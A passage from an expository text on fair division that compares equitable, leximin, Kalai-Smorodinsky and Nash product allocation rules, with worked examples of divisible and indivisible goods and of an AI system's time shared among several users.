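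They also find that having more to share can leave someone worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob want only good A, and Carol and Dave want only good C, so each person gets half of the good they want. Now add good B, which is worthless to Bob but worth as much to each of the others as the good they already wanted. Good A is now only half of what Alice values, so she needs more to reach any given level of satisfaction. Everyone ends up with 3/7 of the total value they place on the goods, and Bob's share of A falls from 1/2 to 3/7.

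For burdens such as chores, there is always an equal division that is Pareto optimal, because a party carrying less than the others can take over a little of their work. If the set contains both goods and burdens, there may be no such division, in which case the rule gives no answer.

### Equal fractions of the possible gain

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from what happens if the parties fail to agree. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, consider two parties. Let dᵢ be party i's satisfaction without an agreement and Mᵢ, as in Pivato's formula, the most it could get from an agreement that leaves nobody worse off. The solution is the Pareto optimal outcome at which

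(U₁ − d₁) / (M₁ − d₁) = (U₂ − d₂) / (M₂ − d₂).

Each party gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. Suppose Alice and Bob rate three cuisines by how much better sharing each one would be than eating separately, and this time Thai food is a real compromise.

| | Italian | Thai | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob's gain | 0 | 4 | 5 |

If they eat Thai food five times out of six and Italian food the rest of the time, Alice gains 6⅔ out of a possible 10 and Bob gains 3⅓ out of a possible 5, so each gets two thirds of their possible gain. To equalise the gains themselves, they would eat Thai food five times out of seven and Indian food the other two, and each would gain about 4.3.

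Kalai and Smorodinsky prove that this is the only solution that meets four conditions. It is Pareto optimal, it treats the parties alike, and it doesn't depend on the zero or unit of their ratings. Fourth, if new options increase what Bob can get at every level of satisfaction for Alice, without changing the range of levels open to her, Bob must not end up with less. The older Nash product rule, applied to the two gains, meets the first three conditions but not the fourth.

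If nobody gets any of the goods when the parties fail to agree, each party's greatest possible gain is the value it places on the whole set. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then gives two parties the same satisfaction as the egalitarian-equivalent rule. With three or more parties, giving each the same fraction of its greatest possible gain can require waste, for the same reason that giving them equal values can. Leximin can be applied to the fractions instead.

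### Existence and computation for divisible goods

Dubins and Spanier proved in 1961 that an equitable division of a cake always exists. Later work showed that each party can get a single unbroken piece. *Fair Division Beyond Monotone Valuations with Applications to Equitable Graph Partitioning* (2025) describes a recent extension in which the pieces can be assigned to the parties in any left-to-right order. The extension holds even if extra cake sometimes makes a piece worse, as long as no piece is worse than nothing.

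A division that is both equitable and envy-free always exists. *Cake Cutting* states a theorem that the mathematician Noga Alon proved in 1987. If the values of n parties vary continuously along the cake, n² − n cuts are enough to form n shares that every party values at exactly 1/n. For three parties, that means six cuts and seven pieces, grouped into three shares. Nobody envies anyone else, but everyone gets only the proportional minimum, even when differences in taste would allow them all to do better.

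With two parties, an equitable division can also be Pareto optimal and envy-free. Three parties may have to give up one of these properties, as J. H. Reijnierse showed with an example involving three divisible goods.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Bob | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Carl | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The only equitable and Pareto optimal division gives good 1 to Alice, good 2 to Bob and good 3 to Carl. Each values their own share at 40 points, but Alice would rather have Bob's, which is worth 50 to her. Giving everyone a third of each good removes the envy and keeps their satisfaction equal, but leaves each with only 33⅓ points.

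Equality and Pareto optimality are sometimes incompatible even when envy-freeness isn't required. *On Maxsum Fair Cake Divisions*, by Brams, Feldman and colleagues, describes a cake of which two parties want only the first tenth, while a third values all of it evenly. Equality limits each party to at most half of what it wants, because the first two have to share that tenth. The third could have the other nine tenths of the cake but can take only five, so four tenths go to waste. This can't happen if every party places some value on every part of the cake, because a better-off party can then always pass a sliver to a worse-off one.

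Finding an equitable division is harder than proving that one exists. *The Landscape of Almost Equitable Allocations* (Hosseini, Sethia and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang that no procedure with a bounded number of steps can always find an exactly equitable division. This is because a party's values along a cake can follow any curve, and each question to the party reveals only a little of it. Adjusted winner avoids this problem because each party's values are a short list of numbers.

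Approximate equality takes few steps. With two parties, a referee can try a cut in the middle, ask each party what its piece is worth, and move the cut to enlarge the piece of whichever party reported the lower value. If each new cut halves the stretch where the two values could be equal, ten rounds narrow it to about a thousandth of the cake.

### Items that nobody can split

When items must stay whole, exact equality is often impossible. Even deciding whether an equal division exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues (2019), in *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, study two approximate versions. For every pair of parties i and j, where j has at least one good:

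| Standard | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equitable up to one good | uᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ uⱼ(Sⱼ without g) for at least one good g in Sⱼ |
| Equitable up to any good | uᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ uⱼ(Sⱼ without g) for every good g in Sⱼ that j values above 0 |

Suppose one party has a single good worth 10 to it, and another has two goods worth 50 and 5 to it. The division is equitable up to one good, because removing the good worth 50 leaves the second party with 5, which is less than the first party's 10. It is not equitable up to any good, because removing the good worth 5 instead leaves the second party with 50, which is more than 10.

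A greedy algorithm always meets the stricter standard if a party's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the goods in it. In each round, the least satisfied party takes its favourite remaining good.

| Round | Who chooses | Setting | Group 1's total | Group 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group 1 (tie) | Profanity | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | Group 2 | Advertising | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | Group 2 | Off-topic posts | 50 | 55 |
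| 4 | Group 1 | Political posts | 80 | 55 |

The totals are 25 points apart, but removing either of group 1's settings would leave that group with at most 50 points, less than group 2's total.

The algorithm works because each party takes its goods in order of preference, so its latest good is the one it values least. Just before taking that good, the party was no better off than anyone else. Nobody's total has fallen since, so removing the good leaves the party with no more than anyone else has. Removing any other good would lower its total by at least as much. Freeman and colleagues credit the result to a 2014 paper by Laurent Gourvès and colleagues.

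The standard doesn't set a fixed limit on inequality. The gap between two parties can be as large as the better-off party's least valued good, so a division of a few very valuable items can pass even if one party gets nothing.

The greedy algorithm can also miss trades that would benefit everyone. Freeman and colleagues show that leximin avoids this problem if every party values every good above zero. Suppose leximin left party i worse off than party j even after some good was removed from j's bundle. Moving that good to i would leave both better off than i was before, without affecting anyone else, so the original division could not have been the leximin one. Leximin is therefore equitable up to any good, and it is Pareto optimal by construction. If some values are zero, a division with both properties may not exist.

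Finding the leximin division of indivisible goods is computationally hard. Freeman and colleagues provide a faster algorithm that, when all values are positive, always finds a division that is Pareto optimal and equitable up to one good. Its running time grows with the size of the numbers the parties use to value the goods, so it is practical when each party has a limited number of points to spread across them.

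### When items interact or do harm

Adding up a party's values item by item is often unrealistic. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a firm that would value a new employee highly unless its team already had several people with the same expertise. In the forum example, a strict rule on profanity might matter less to a group that had already won a strict rule on political posts.

Burdens can make even approximate equality impossible. Hosseini and colleagues use a standard called *equitability up to one item*, under which removing one good from the better-off party or one burden from the worse-off party must be enough to eliminate the better-off party's lead. Suppose one party values each of two items at 1 and the other values each at −1. If each party gets one item, their totals are 1 and −1, and removing either item still leaves the first party ahead. Giving both items to one party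 also fails. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that the parties agree on whether the whole set is good or bad overall.

With two parties, this assumption is enough no matter how the items interact. If both consider the whole set good, the algorithm lines up the items and moves a divider past them one at a time, like the referee's sliding cut. It stops when party 1's value for the items on the left first exceeds party 2's value for the items on the right. Either this division or the one just before it is equitable up to one item. If the later division fails, party 1 is ahead even without the item the divider just passed. The earlier division then succeeds, because party 2 still has that item and is at least level, but would be behind without it.

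With three or more parties, such a division may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-complete. Hosseini and colleagues prove that one always exists in two broad cases where everyone considers the whole set good overall, and they give a fast algorithm for finding it. In the first case, each party can sort the items into goods and burdens, although the parties may sort them differently. In the second, each additional item is worth less to a party the more it already has. Like the greedy algorithm, theirs repeatedly gives the least satisfied party an item that doesn't make that party worse off. It stops early if giving all the remaining items to one party would meet the standard.

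Hosseini and colleagues also settle the case in which items can interact in any way but no bundle is worse than nothing. *Approximately Envy-free and Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Items for Non-monotone Valuations* (2025) had shown that removing at most one item from each of two parties' bundles eliminates the inequality between them. Hosseini and colleagues prove that there is always a division for which removing a single item is enough. Their method searches through sets of items, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of items.

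## When equal outcomes leave parties with nothing they value

Equality by itself puts no lower limit on what people get, so a procedure can equalise satisfaction exactly and leave every party with nothing they value. Adjusted winner and leximin avoid this because their outcomes are also Pareto optimal.

### Equality sets no minimum

In the earlier example, three people share an AI system. Two value only option A, the third values only option B, and in option C the system does nothing. If the system spends a share a of its time on A and a share b on B, the three people's satisfactions are a, a and b. Under an equitable policy a equals b, so their common level of satisfaction can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

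Caiata and colleagues define an objective that only minimises inequality. It averages the squared difference in satisfaction over all pairs of parties. Here the average is

D = [0 + (a − b)² + (a − b)²] / 3 = 2(a − b)² / 3.

| Policy | Satisfaction | D |
|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 1/10, 1/10, 1/10 | 0 |
| All C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two thirds A, one third B | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 0.07 |
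| All A | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |

The top three policies all have a perfect score of 0, so a developer who trains a system on this objective alone can't control which of them it learns. Doing nothing also scores better than the policy of two thirds A and one third B, even though all three people would prefer that policy to doing nothing.

Caiata and colleagues' own version of the example has only options A and B. Any time not spent on A goes to B, so the only equitable policy splits the time equally between them. The minimum of 1/2 comes from the list of options, not from the objective, and adding an option that is worth nothing to anyone removes it. If a policy gives everyone a level t, mixing it with such an option can give everyone the same level anywhere between 0 and t.

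Equal outcomes can also be worthless even when nothing is left over. Ianovski describes two people sharing a cake, one who values only the left half and one who values only the right. If each gets the half the other wants, they have shared out the whole cake, but both value their share at 0.

The problem is worse if the developer has to pick one fixed option. Option C is then the only equitable choice, so a rule that requires equality leaves everyone with nothing.

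Minimising inequality can reduce total satisfaction even in less contrived cases. Caiata and colleagues simulated 7,776 groups of two to ten parties, with ratings drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.5. The policies that minimised inequality achieved 86% of the highest possible total satisfaction on average. Policies that made the worst-off party as well off as possible achieved 96%, and they scored 0.99 for equality on a scale where the most equal policy scores 1. Small gaps barely lower that score because the scale squares the differences. Two parties at 0.5 and 0.6 would also score 0.99 if exact equality was possible.

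Some of the loss arises even when people prefer the same option. Suppose one party rates option X at 1 and another rates it at 0.8, while both rate option Y at 0.2. Spending all the time on Y minimises inequality, but both parties would be at least four times as satisfied with X. If each party's ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, X would give both parties 1 and would also be equitable.

### What restores the minimum

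Suppose each party's full satisfaction is 1, so that a proportional share is 1/n. An outcome guarantees every party that share if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome is equitable, so every party has the same satisfaction t.
2. The outcome is Pareto optimal.
3. Some feasible outcome, which may be a different one, gives every party at least 1/n.

If t were less than 1/n, the outcome in condition 3 would give every party more than t. The original outcome would then not be Pareto optimal, which contradicts condition 2.

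The argument works for any number in place of 1/n. If some outcome gives everyone at least 0.4, an equitable and Pareto optimal outcome must do so too. Such an outcome therefore makes the worst-off party's level as high as possible, which is 1/2 in the three-person example.

Dropping any of the conditions breaks the guarantee. In the same example, doing nothing meets condition 1 but not condition 2, and spending all the time on A meets condition 2 but not condition 1.

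Condition 3 can fail when the parties have to make a single choice. Suppose Alice and Bob are going out to dinner once. Alice rates Italian food at 1 and Indian food at 0, Bob has the opposite ratings, and both rate Thai food at 0.3. Thai food is equitable, and it is Pareto optimal because each alternative is worse for one of them. But it gives each only 0.3, less than the proportional share of 0.5, and no option gives both 0.5. If they eat out regularly, they can alternate between Italian and Indian food and average 0.5 each, so always eating Thai food is no longer Pareto optimal.

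The proof also assumes that full satisfaction has the same value for every party. Otherwise, a party can fall far below its share, as with the earlier cake worth 10 to one party and 1 to the other. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017), in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting*, make the same point with an arbitrarily large number M in place of 10. As M grows, the party that values the cake at M gets a fraction of it that approaches zero.

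Leximin has the same weakness if it uses raw numbers. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2015) gives an example with two slices.

| | Left slice | Right slice | Whole cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Bob | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Carl | 21 | 9 | 30 |

On these numbers, leximin splits the left slice between Alice and Bob, who get 6 each, and gives Carl the right slice, worth 9. Carl's 9 is the highest of the three, but it is only 3/10 of what the whole cake is worth to him, less than a third. If the values are rescaled so that everyone values the whole cake at 1, leximin also gives Carl a sixth of the left slice, and all three end up with 5/12.

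A rule can secure a minimum without being Pareto optimal. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai describe one that gives each of n parties exactly 1/n. Each party marks the point at which the cake to the left is worth 1/n of the whole. Whoever made the leftmost mark takes that piece, the others repeat the process with what remains, and they throw away the rest at the end. On the cake where one person wants the left half and another wants the right, this rule gives each of them 1/2, though both could have had 1. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai offer the rule only as a benchmark, and its one attraction is that nobody ends up worse off when there is more cake to share.

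### When exact equality forces everyone to zero

Sometimes no outcome is both equitable and Pareto optimal, so the proof does not apply. A natural fallback is to choose the highest level at which everyone can be equally satisfied. For divisible goods, this still secures a proportional share, because we can start from any division that gives everyone at least 1/n and trim the larger shares until all are worth the same as the smallest.

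Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that this works even if the parties must hand out the whole cake and each must get one unbroken piece. They compare a proportional division with an equitable one that keeps the parties in the same left-to-right order. If everyone had less in the equitable division, the first party's piece would have to end earlier and the last party's piece would have to start later. With two parties, the single cut would have to move left and right at once, which is impossible. With more parties, some piece in between would have to extend further in both directions, so its owner couldn't have less than in the proportional division.

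The fallback can fail completely for a shared policy, because nobody can reduce one party's benefit from an option without affecting the other parties. For example, three parties might share options X, Y and C, where C does nothing.

| | X | Y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Party 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Party 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the system spends a fraction x of its time on X and y on Y, the three parties' satisfactions are x + y/2, x and y, respectively. The first two are equal only if y = 0. Party 3 then has nothing, so equality requires x = 0 as well, which makes doing nothing the only equitable policy.

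Yet splitting the time equally between X and Y would give the parties 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, all well above a third. The only obstacle to equality is that party 1 gets some extra benefit from Y. The result would be the same if party 1 rated Y at 0.001. Leximin chooses the equal split of time because it doesn't require equal outcomes.

### When only some parties get nothing

If every party is equally satisfied by its own measure, one party can have 0 satisfaction only if they all do. But if the equality is only approximate, or applies to something other than each party's actual satisfaction, some parties can be left with nothing while others have plenty.

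Equal amounts of land, money or time can be worth very different amounts to different people. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai note that a large plot can hold a house, while many small, scattered patches of the same land are practically useless. Suppose two heirs divide a field into a hundred narrow strips and take alternate ones. They have equal areas, but if one wants to grow vegetables and the other wants to build, the one who wants to build may have nothing of use. Similarly, a forum's moderation model could follow each of two groups' rules in half of all disputed cases. If every case that matters to one group is decided by the other group's rules, the first group gets nothing it values. A developer who equalises a proxy score in training runs the same risk.

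**Near-equality.** A division can be equal up to one good even if one party gets nothing. This is unavoidable when two parties divide a single good, but the standard also allows losses that are easy to avoid. Suppose one party values each of two goods at 50 points, while the other values good 1 at 100 and good 2 at 0. If the first party takes good 1 and the second takes good 2, they have 50 and 0. This counts as equal up to any good, because removing the first party's only good leaves it with 0. Swapping the goods would give them 50 and 100. The greedy algorithm from the previous section can produce the worse division if the first party chooses first and takes good 1. Requiring Pareto optimality would rule out that division.

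When the parties are groups, a group can do well on average while some of its members do badly. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan (2015), in *Fair Cake-Cutting among Families*, study two families of three who divide four plots of land. Each person values all the land at 96, so half is 48. If one family takes three plots, the members of the other family value the remaining plot at 30, 30 and 90. Their average is 50, so the division counts as proportional on average, although two of the three get less than a third of the land's value. If each family took two plots instead, all six people would get land they each value at 90.

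Two groups can have the same average value even if a member of one group gets nothing they value. For example, if both members of one group have a value of 1/2 and the members of another have values of 1 and 0, both groups average 1/2. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan add that averaging makes sense only if the members' values are on a common scale.

One alternative is to require that every member of every family get a proportional share. This is always possible, but it may mean cutting the land into at least as many pieces as there are people. The other is to require this for only a certain fraction of each family. With two families, a single cut can always satisfy at least half the members of each, but the rest have no guarantee.

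A lottery can give everyone the same expected satisfaction and still leave most people with nothing. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, discuss the simplest case, which gives all the goods to one party picked at random. Before the draw, each of n parties expects 1/n of the total value, so the lottery is both equitable and proportional. After it, one party has everything and the others have nothing. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) calls this final allocation highly unfair.

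*Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) points out that when there are two goods and two parties, a lottery that gives the winner both goods creates easily avoidable unfairness, since each party could have had one. Expected values also describe a party's position properly only if that party is indifferent to risk.

Repeating the draw makes it less likely that someone gets nothing. If a system tosses a coin once to choose between A and B and keeps to the result, the person who values B has a 50% chance of getting nothing. If it tosses a new coin for each of ten decisions, that chance falls to 1 in 1,024.

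For decisions that can't be repeated, researchers look for lotteries in which every possible result is also approximately fair. Hosseini, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees*, report Bhaskar and colleagues' finding that, with two parties, some lottery always gives both the same expected satisfaction and leaves them equal up to one good after the draw. With three or more, such a lottery may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard. Hosseini, Xia and colleagues prove that one always exists if each party values every good at either 0 or 1 and all parties value the same number of goods. Even then, equality up to one good allows a party to end up with nothing if there are too few goods.

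### A party that no option can satisfy

Suppose a fourth person joins the three who share options A, B and C, and rates every option at 0 because they want only something the system can't do. Strict equality requires everyone to have 0, so the system has to do nothing, and the other three each lose the 1/2 they could have had. Critics of equality call this levelling down. Strict equality also gives everyone a veto, because any party could make the system do nothing by reporting that it values none of the options.

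Leximin handles this case better. The fourth person has 0 under every policy, so leximin maximizes the next-lowest satisfaction. This splits the time between A and B and gives satisfactions of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai similarly prove that when a cake is divided by leximin, one party can be worse off than another only if it sees no value in the other's piece.

A proportional standard doesn't hold the others back either. The fourth person could get no more than 0 even by dictating every decision, so their proportional share is 0 and every policy provides it. Bogomolnaia and colleagues leave such parties out when they divide goods. This makes no difference to those parties, but it raises everyone else's proportional share, here from 1/4 to 1/3.

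Published methods for near-equality can also level down. The sliding-divider algorithm for two parties, which Hosseini and colleagues described in 2025, gives party 1 everything if party 1 values the whole set of items at 0. Both parties then have bundles they value at 0, which satisfies the standard, even if party 2 would have valued every item. If all the items are goods, the standard would also have allowed party 2 to have its favourite item, but not two items it values, because it would still be ahead after one was removed.

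Parties who can be satisfied only slightly are harder to deal with. Suppose the fourth person rates A at 0.1 instead of 0, on a scale where everyone else's favourite is worth 1. If a is the share of time for A and the rest goes to B, the fourth person has 0.1a and the third has 1 − a. Leximin makes these equal:

0.1a = 1 − a, so a = 10/11.

The third person falls from 1/2 to 1/11, while the fourth gains only about 0.04 compared with an equal split of time. If the fourth person rated A at 0.01, the third would have just 1/101. If that rating were exactly 0, the third person's satisfaction would return to 1/2. Under leximin, then, a party that nobody can help has no effect on the result, but almost everything is given up for a party that can be helped very slightly. Rescaling the fourth person's ratings so that their best available option is worth 1 restores the even split, but it also discards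 the information that this person gets little from any option, which some people would regard as the reason to help.

When goods are indivisible, rescaling isn't always enough. The 2026 paper by Hosseini and colleagues contains an example with three parties and six goods. One version, in points out of 100, looks like this.

| | Good 1 | Each of the other five goods |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 95 | 1 |
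| Bob | 95 | 1 |
| Carol | 16⅔ | 16⅔ |

Only one of Alice and Bob can have good 1, and the other can get at most 5 points. Equality up to one good therefore limits Carol to a single good, because if she had two, removing one would still leave her with 16⅔ points. Her single good is worth half of her proportional share of 33⅓, and the goods she gives up add at most a few points to anyone else's total. Hosseini and colleagues use the example to show that equality up to one good can conflict with envy-freeness up to one good. If Carol has at most one good, Alice or Bob must have at least three, and Carol would envy that person even if one of those goods were removed. If Alice and Bob could take turns with good 1, each could get almost half of what they want, and Carol could have several of the other goods.

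### Six goods and three parties

Leximin is both Pareto optimal and equal up to any good if every party places some value on every good. In their paper on equitable allocations, Freeman and colleagues show what can go wrong if some values are zero.

| | Goods 1, 2 and 3 | Goods 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 1 each | 0 |
| Party 2 | 0 | 1 each |
| Party 3 | 0 | 1 each |

A Pareto optimal division must give goods 1 to 3 to party 1, because nobody else values them. The other two parties must share goods 4 to 6, so one of them gets at most one good. Removing a good from party 1 leaves it with two, which is still more than that party has, so no division is both Pareto optimal and equal up to one good.

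Normalisation doesn't help, because every party already values the whole set at 3. Getting close to equality means taking a good from party 1 and giving it to a party that doesn't want it. A proportional standard doesn't conflict with Pareto optimality here, because each party's proportional share is 1 and a Pareto optimal division can give the parties 3, 2 and 1.

The conflict disappears if each party values the goods it doesn't want at a tiny amount, such as 0.001. Leximin then moves one of party 1's goods to whichever other party has only one, leaving the parties with 2, 2 and 1.001. This division is Pareto optimal and equal up to any good, but only because the recipient gains 0.001 from a good that was worth a whole point to party 1. Pareto optimality only rules out changes that hurt someone and help nobody, so it allows one party to lose a lot for another to gain very little.

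Freeman and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a division can be both Pareto optimal and equal up to one good is strongly NP-hard, so no fast method is known even when the values are small numbers. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, splitting a list of numbers into r groups that each add up to T. They turn each number into a good that r parties value at that number. They then add one more party, which values only two extra goods, each worth T to it and nothing to anyone else.

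A Pareto optimal division has to give both extra goods to the last party. Removing one of them leaves that party with T, so near-equality requires each of the other r parties to have at least T. Their goods are worth rT in total, so each must have exactly T, and their bundles solve the puzzle. A fast method for finding such divisions would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. If every value is 0 or 1, as in the six-goods example, Freeman and colleagues do have a fast method.

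## Procedures that guarantee each party a share

Random dictator gives every party an equal turn to have whatever it likes best. This guarantees proportional shares if nobody rates any option below zero. But each party uses its turns without regard to the others, so they can miss a compromise that all of them would prefer.

### Compromises that equal turns miss

Suppose Alice and Bob rate three cuisines like this.

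| | Italian | Thai | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

If Alice and Bob take turns choosing, Alice picks Italian food and Bob picks Indian, so each averages 0.5. Eating Thai food every time would give each of them 0.9.

*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) uses an example of this form to prove that no rule can spend each person's share only on that person's favourites and always be Pareto optimal. It compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Alice does better by spending her turns on Italian food whatever Bob does with his, and Bob does better by spending his on Indian food whatever Alice does. Yet both would gain if they both switched to Thai.

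Brandl and colleagues' main real-world case involves money instead of time. Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit organisation, and in 2017 more than 10 million did so, directing over €300 million in total. Each taxpayer names a single organisation, although many would presumably be happy to support any of several. They argue that if the government knew which ones, it could probably find an allocation that everyone preferred.

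A party that likes several options equally can use its turn to help others without reducing its own satisfaction. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues study people who either like or dislike each option, and measure a person's satisfaction by the share of time given to options they like. Under the *conditional utilitarian rule*, each of the n people controls 1/n of the time and divides it equally among whichever of their liked options have the most supporters. One of the paper's examples, adapted here, has five people and four options.

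| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | likes | likes | | |
| Person 2 | likes | | likes | |
| Person 3 | | likes | | likes |
| Person 4 | | | likes | likes |
| Person 5 | | | | likes |

D has three supporters and the other options have two each. Persons 3, 4 and 5 therefore give their time to D, while person 1 splits theirs between A and B, and person 2 between A and C. The system spends 20% of its time on A, 10% on B, 10% on C and 60% on D.

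This is still wasteful, because if the system dropped B and C and spent 30% of its time on A and 70% on D, person 5 would rise from 60% to 70% and nobody else would lose. The waste can be larger in bigger groups, but it has a limit. For 1,000 people, Aziz and colleagues' bound implies that no other policy could make everyone more than about 3.7 times as satisfied.

### The Nash product rule

The Nash product rule avoids this waste by choosing the policy p that maximises

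U₁(p) × U₂(p) × … × Uₙ(p).

The chosen policy is always Pareto optimal, because if one party's satisfaction could rise without anyone else's falling, the product could rise too. For Alice and Bob, the product is 0.81 if they always eat Thai food and 0.25 if they alternate between Italian and Indian, so the rule chooses Thai.

The rule also guarantees every party a proportional share. To see why, let p be the policy it chooses and q any other policy. If the system moves a small fraction ε of its time from p to q, party i's satisfaction becomes

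(1 − ε)Uᵢ(p) + εUᵢ(q) = Uᵢ(p) × [1 + ε(Uᵢ(q)/Uᵢ(p) − 1)].

When ε is very small, we can ignore ε² and higher powers. The change then multiplies the product of all n satisfactions by

1 + ε[U₁(q)/U₁(p) + … + Uₙ(q)/Uₙ(p) − n].

Since p already has the largest product, the expression in square brackets can't be positive. So for every policy q,

U₁(q)/U₁(p) + … + Uₙ(q)/Uₙ(p) ≤ n.

Now let q be the policy of always doing what party i likes best. Party i's term becomes Vᵢ/Uᵢ(p), where Vᵢ is the highest satisfaction party i can get, and all the other terms are at least zero. So Vᵢ/Uᵢ(p) ≤ n, and therefore Uᵢ(p) ≥ Vᵢ/n.

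The proof assumes that the system can divide its time, that nobody rates any option below zero, and that everyone rates at least one option above zero.

In the three-person example, two people value only option A and the third values only option B. If the system spends a share *a* of its time on A and the rest on B, the product of the three people's satisfactions is *a* × *a* × (1 − *a*). This is largest at *a* = 2/3, where their satisfactions are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

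We can check this result with the inequality by testing only the single options, because every policy is a mixture of them. The sum is 3/2 + 3/2 + 0 = 3 for option A and 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 for option B, so neither sum exceeds the number of parties. An even split between A and B fails because the sum for option A is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4.

The same test shows how good a compromise has to be for the rule to choose it. If Alice and Bob both rate Thai food at t, always eating Thai passes when 1/t ≤ 2. The rule therefore chooses Thai food every time if t is above ½ and never if t is below ½.

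Brandl and colleagues prove that people can still divide the chosen policy into n equal turns, with each party's turn spent only on options that party rates above zero. An option that provides half of a party's satisfaction takes up half of that party's turn. This gives a simple way to compute the policy, starting from any policy that spends some time on every option. In each round, every party divides its 1/n of the time in proportion to the satisfaction it got from each option in the previous round, and the turns add up to a new policy. If Alice and Bob start with a third of their meals from each cuisine, the share of Thai meals rises to 47%, 62% and 74% over the first three rounds and exceeds 99% after ten.

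### Groups and the core

A proportional share protects individuals, but it gives people who agree with one another no extra weight. The *core* does. It consists of the policies that no group could improve on for its members using only its proportional part of the decision. A group of s parties out of n *blocks* a policy p if there is another policy q for which

(s/n) × Uᵢ(q) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every member i, with > for at least one. A policy is in the core if no group blocks it. When the group is a single party, this is the proportional guarantee, and when it includes everyone, it is Pareto optimality.

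The even split between A and B in the three-person example is proportional and Pareto optimal, but it is not in the core, because the two people who value A have a claim to two thirds of the time. If they spent that share on A, each would get 2/3 instead of 1/2.

The Nash product rule always chooses a policy in the core. Suppose a group of s parties could block its choice. Each member's ratio Uᵢ(q)/Uᵢ(p) would be at least n/s, and at least one would be higher, so the group's ratios would add up to more than s × n/s = n. But by the inequality above, the ratios for all n parties add up to at most n, and no ratio is negative, so the group's total can't exceed n. Aziz and colleagues note that Brandon Fain, Ashish Goel and Kamesh Munagala had already proved this in 2016 for parties with any non-negative ratings.

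### Guarantees for people who partly agree

*Fair mixing* defines several guarantees for cases where each person either likes or dislikes each option, and these guarantees protect progressively wider groups. The table compares leximin, which puts the worst-off party first, with the conditional utilitarian and Nash product rules. Here, s is the number of people in the group.

| Property | Leximin | Conditional utilitarian | Nash product |
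|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets at least 1/n | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People with identical preferences each get at least s/n | No | Yes | Yes |
| People who all like some option average at least s/n | No | No | Yes |
| The policy is in the core | No | No | Yes |
| The policy is Pareto optimal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody can gain by lying | No | Yes | No |

Leximin ignores how many people hold a view. If 99 people like only A and one likes only B, it splits the time evenly between A and B, just as it would with one person on each side. A person could abstain without changing the result if someone else has exactly the same preferences. Aziz and colleagues think this makes sense for a club that must give all its members some important training, but not for a broadcaster dividing up airtime.

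The third guarantee covers people who agree on one option but not on everything. In the five-person example, persons 1 and 2 both like A and make up two fifths of the group, so they should average at least 0.4. The conditional utilitarian rule gives them only 0.3 each. The Nash product rule assigns 40% of the time to A and 60% to D, so persons 1 and 2 get 0.4 each and the other three get 0.6 each.

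This holds in general because of the inequality from the last proof. If all s members of a group like some option, the sum of 1/Uᵢ(p) over the group is at most n, so the average of 1/Uᵢ(p) is at most n/s. The average of a set of positive numbers is at least one divided by the average of their reciprocals, so the group's average satisfaction is at least s/n, though some members may get less.

The core can protect a group even when no single option is liked by all its members. Suppose person 1 likes only A, person 2 likes A and B, person 3 likes only B, and person 4 likes only C. A policy of 35% A, 35% B and 30% C meets the average guarantee for every group that shares an option. But it is outside the core, because the first three people have a claim to three quarters of the time. If they split that time equally between A and B, they would get options they like 37.5%, 75% and 37.5% of the time,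 instead of 35%, 70% and 35%. Aziz and colleagues point out that neither guarantee implies the other.

These results depend on honest reports. Suppose person 1 likes A and B, person 2 likes only B, and person 3 likes only C. Leximin splits the time between B and C, so person 1's satisfaction is 1/2. If person 1 claims to like only A, leximin gives each option a third of the time, and person 1's satisfaction rises to 2/3 because they also enjoy B. Under the Nash product rule, person 1's satisfaction is 2/3 whether or not they lie.

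Other lies do work under the Nash product rule. For instance, someone can pretend to dislike a popular option so that the rule spends more time on their other choices. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) report in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that no rule can be Pareto optimal, give everybody something and also make lying pointless. They prove that a lie can at most double a person's satisfaction under the Nash product rule. No rule with the average guarantee for groups can have a lower limit. They also prove that the possible gain under leximin grows with the number of options. In their simulations, somebody could gain by lying under the Nash product rule in almost every case, but the gain was always small.

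### Separate decisions over time

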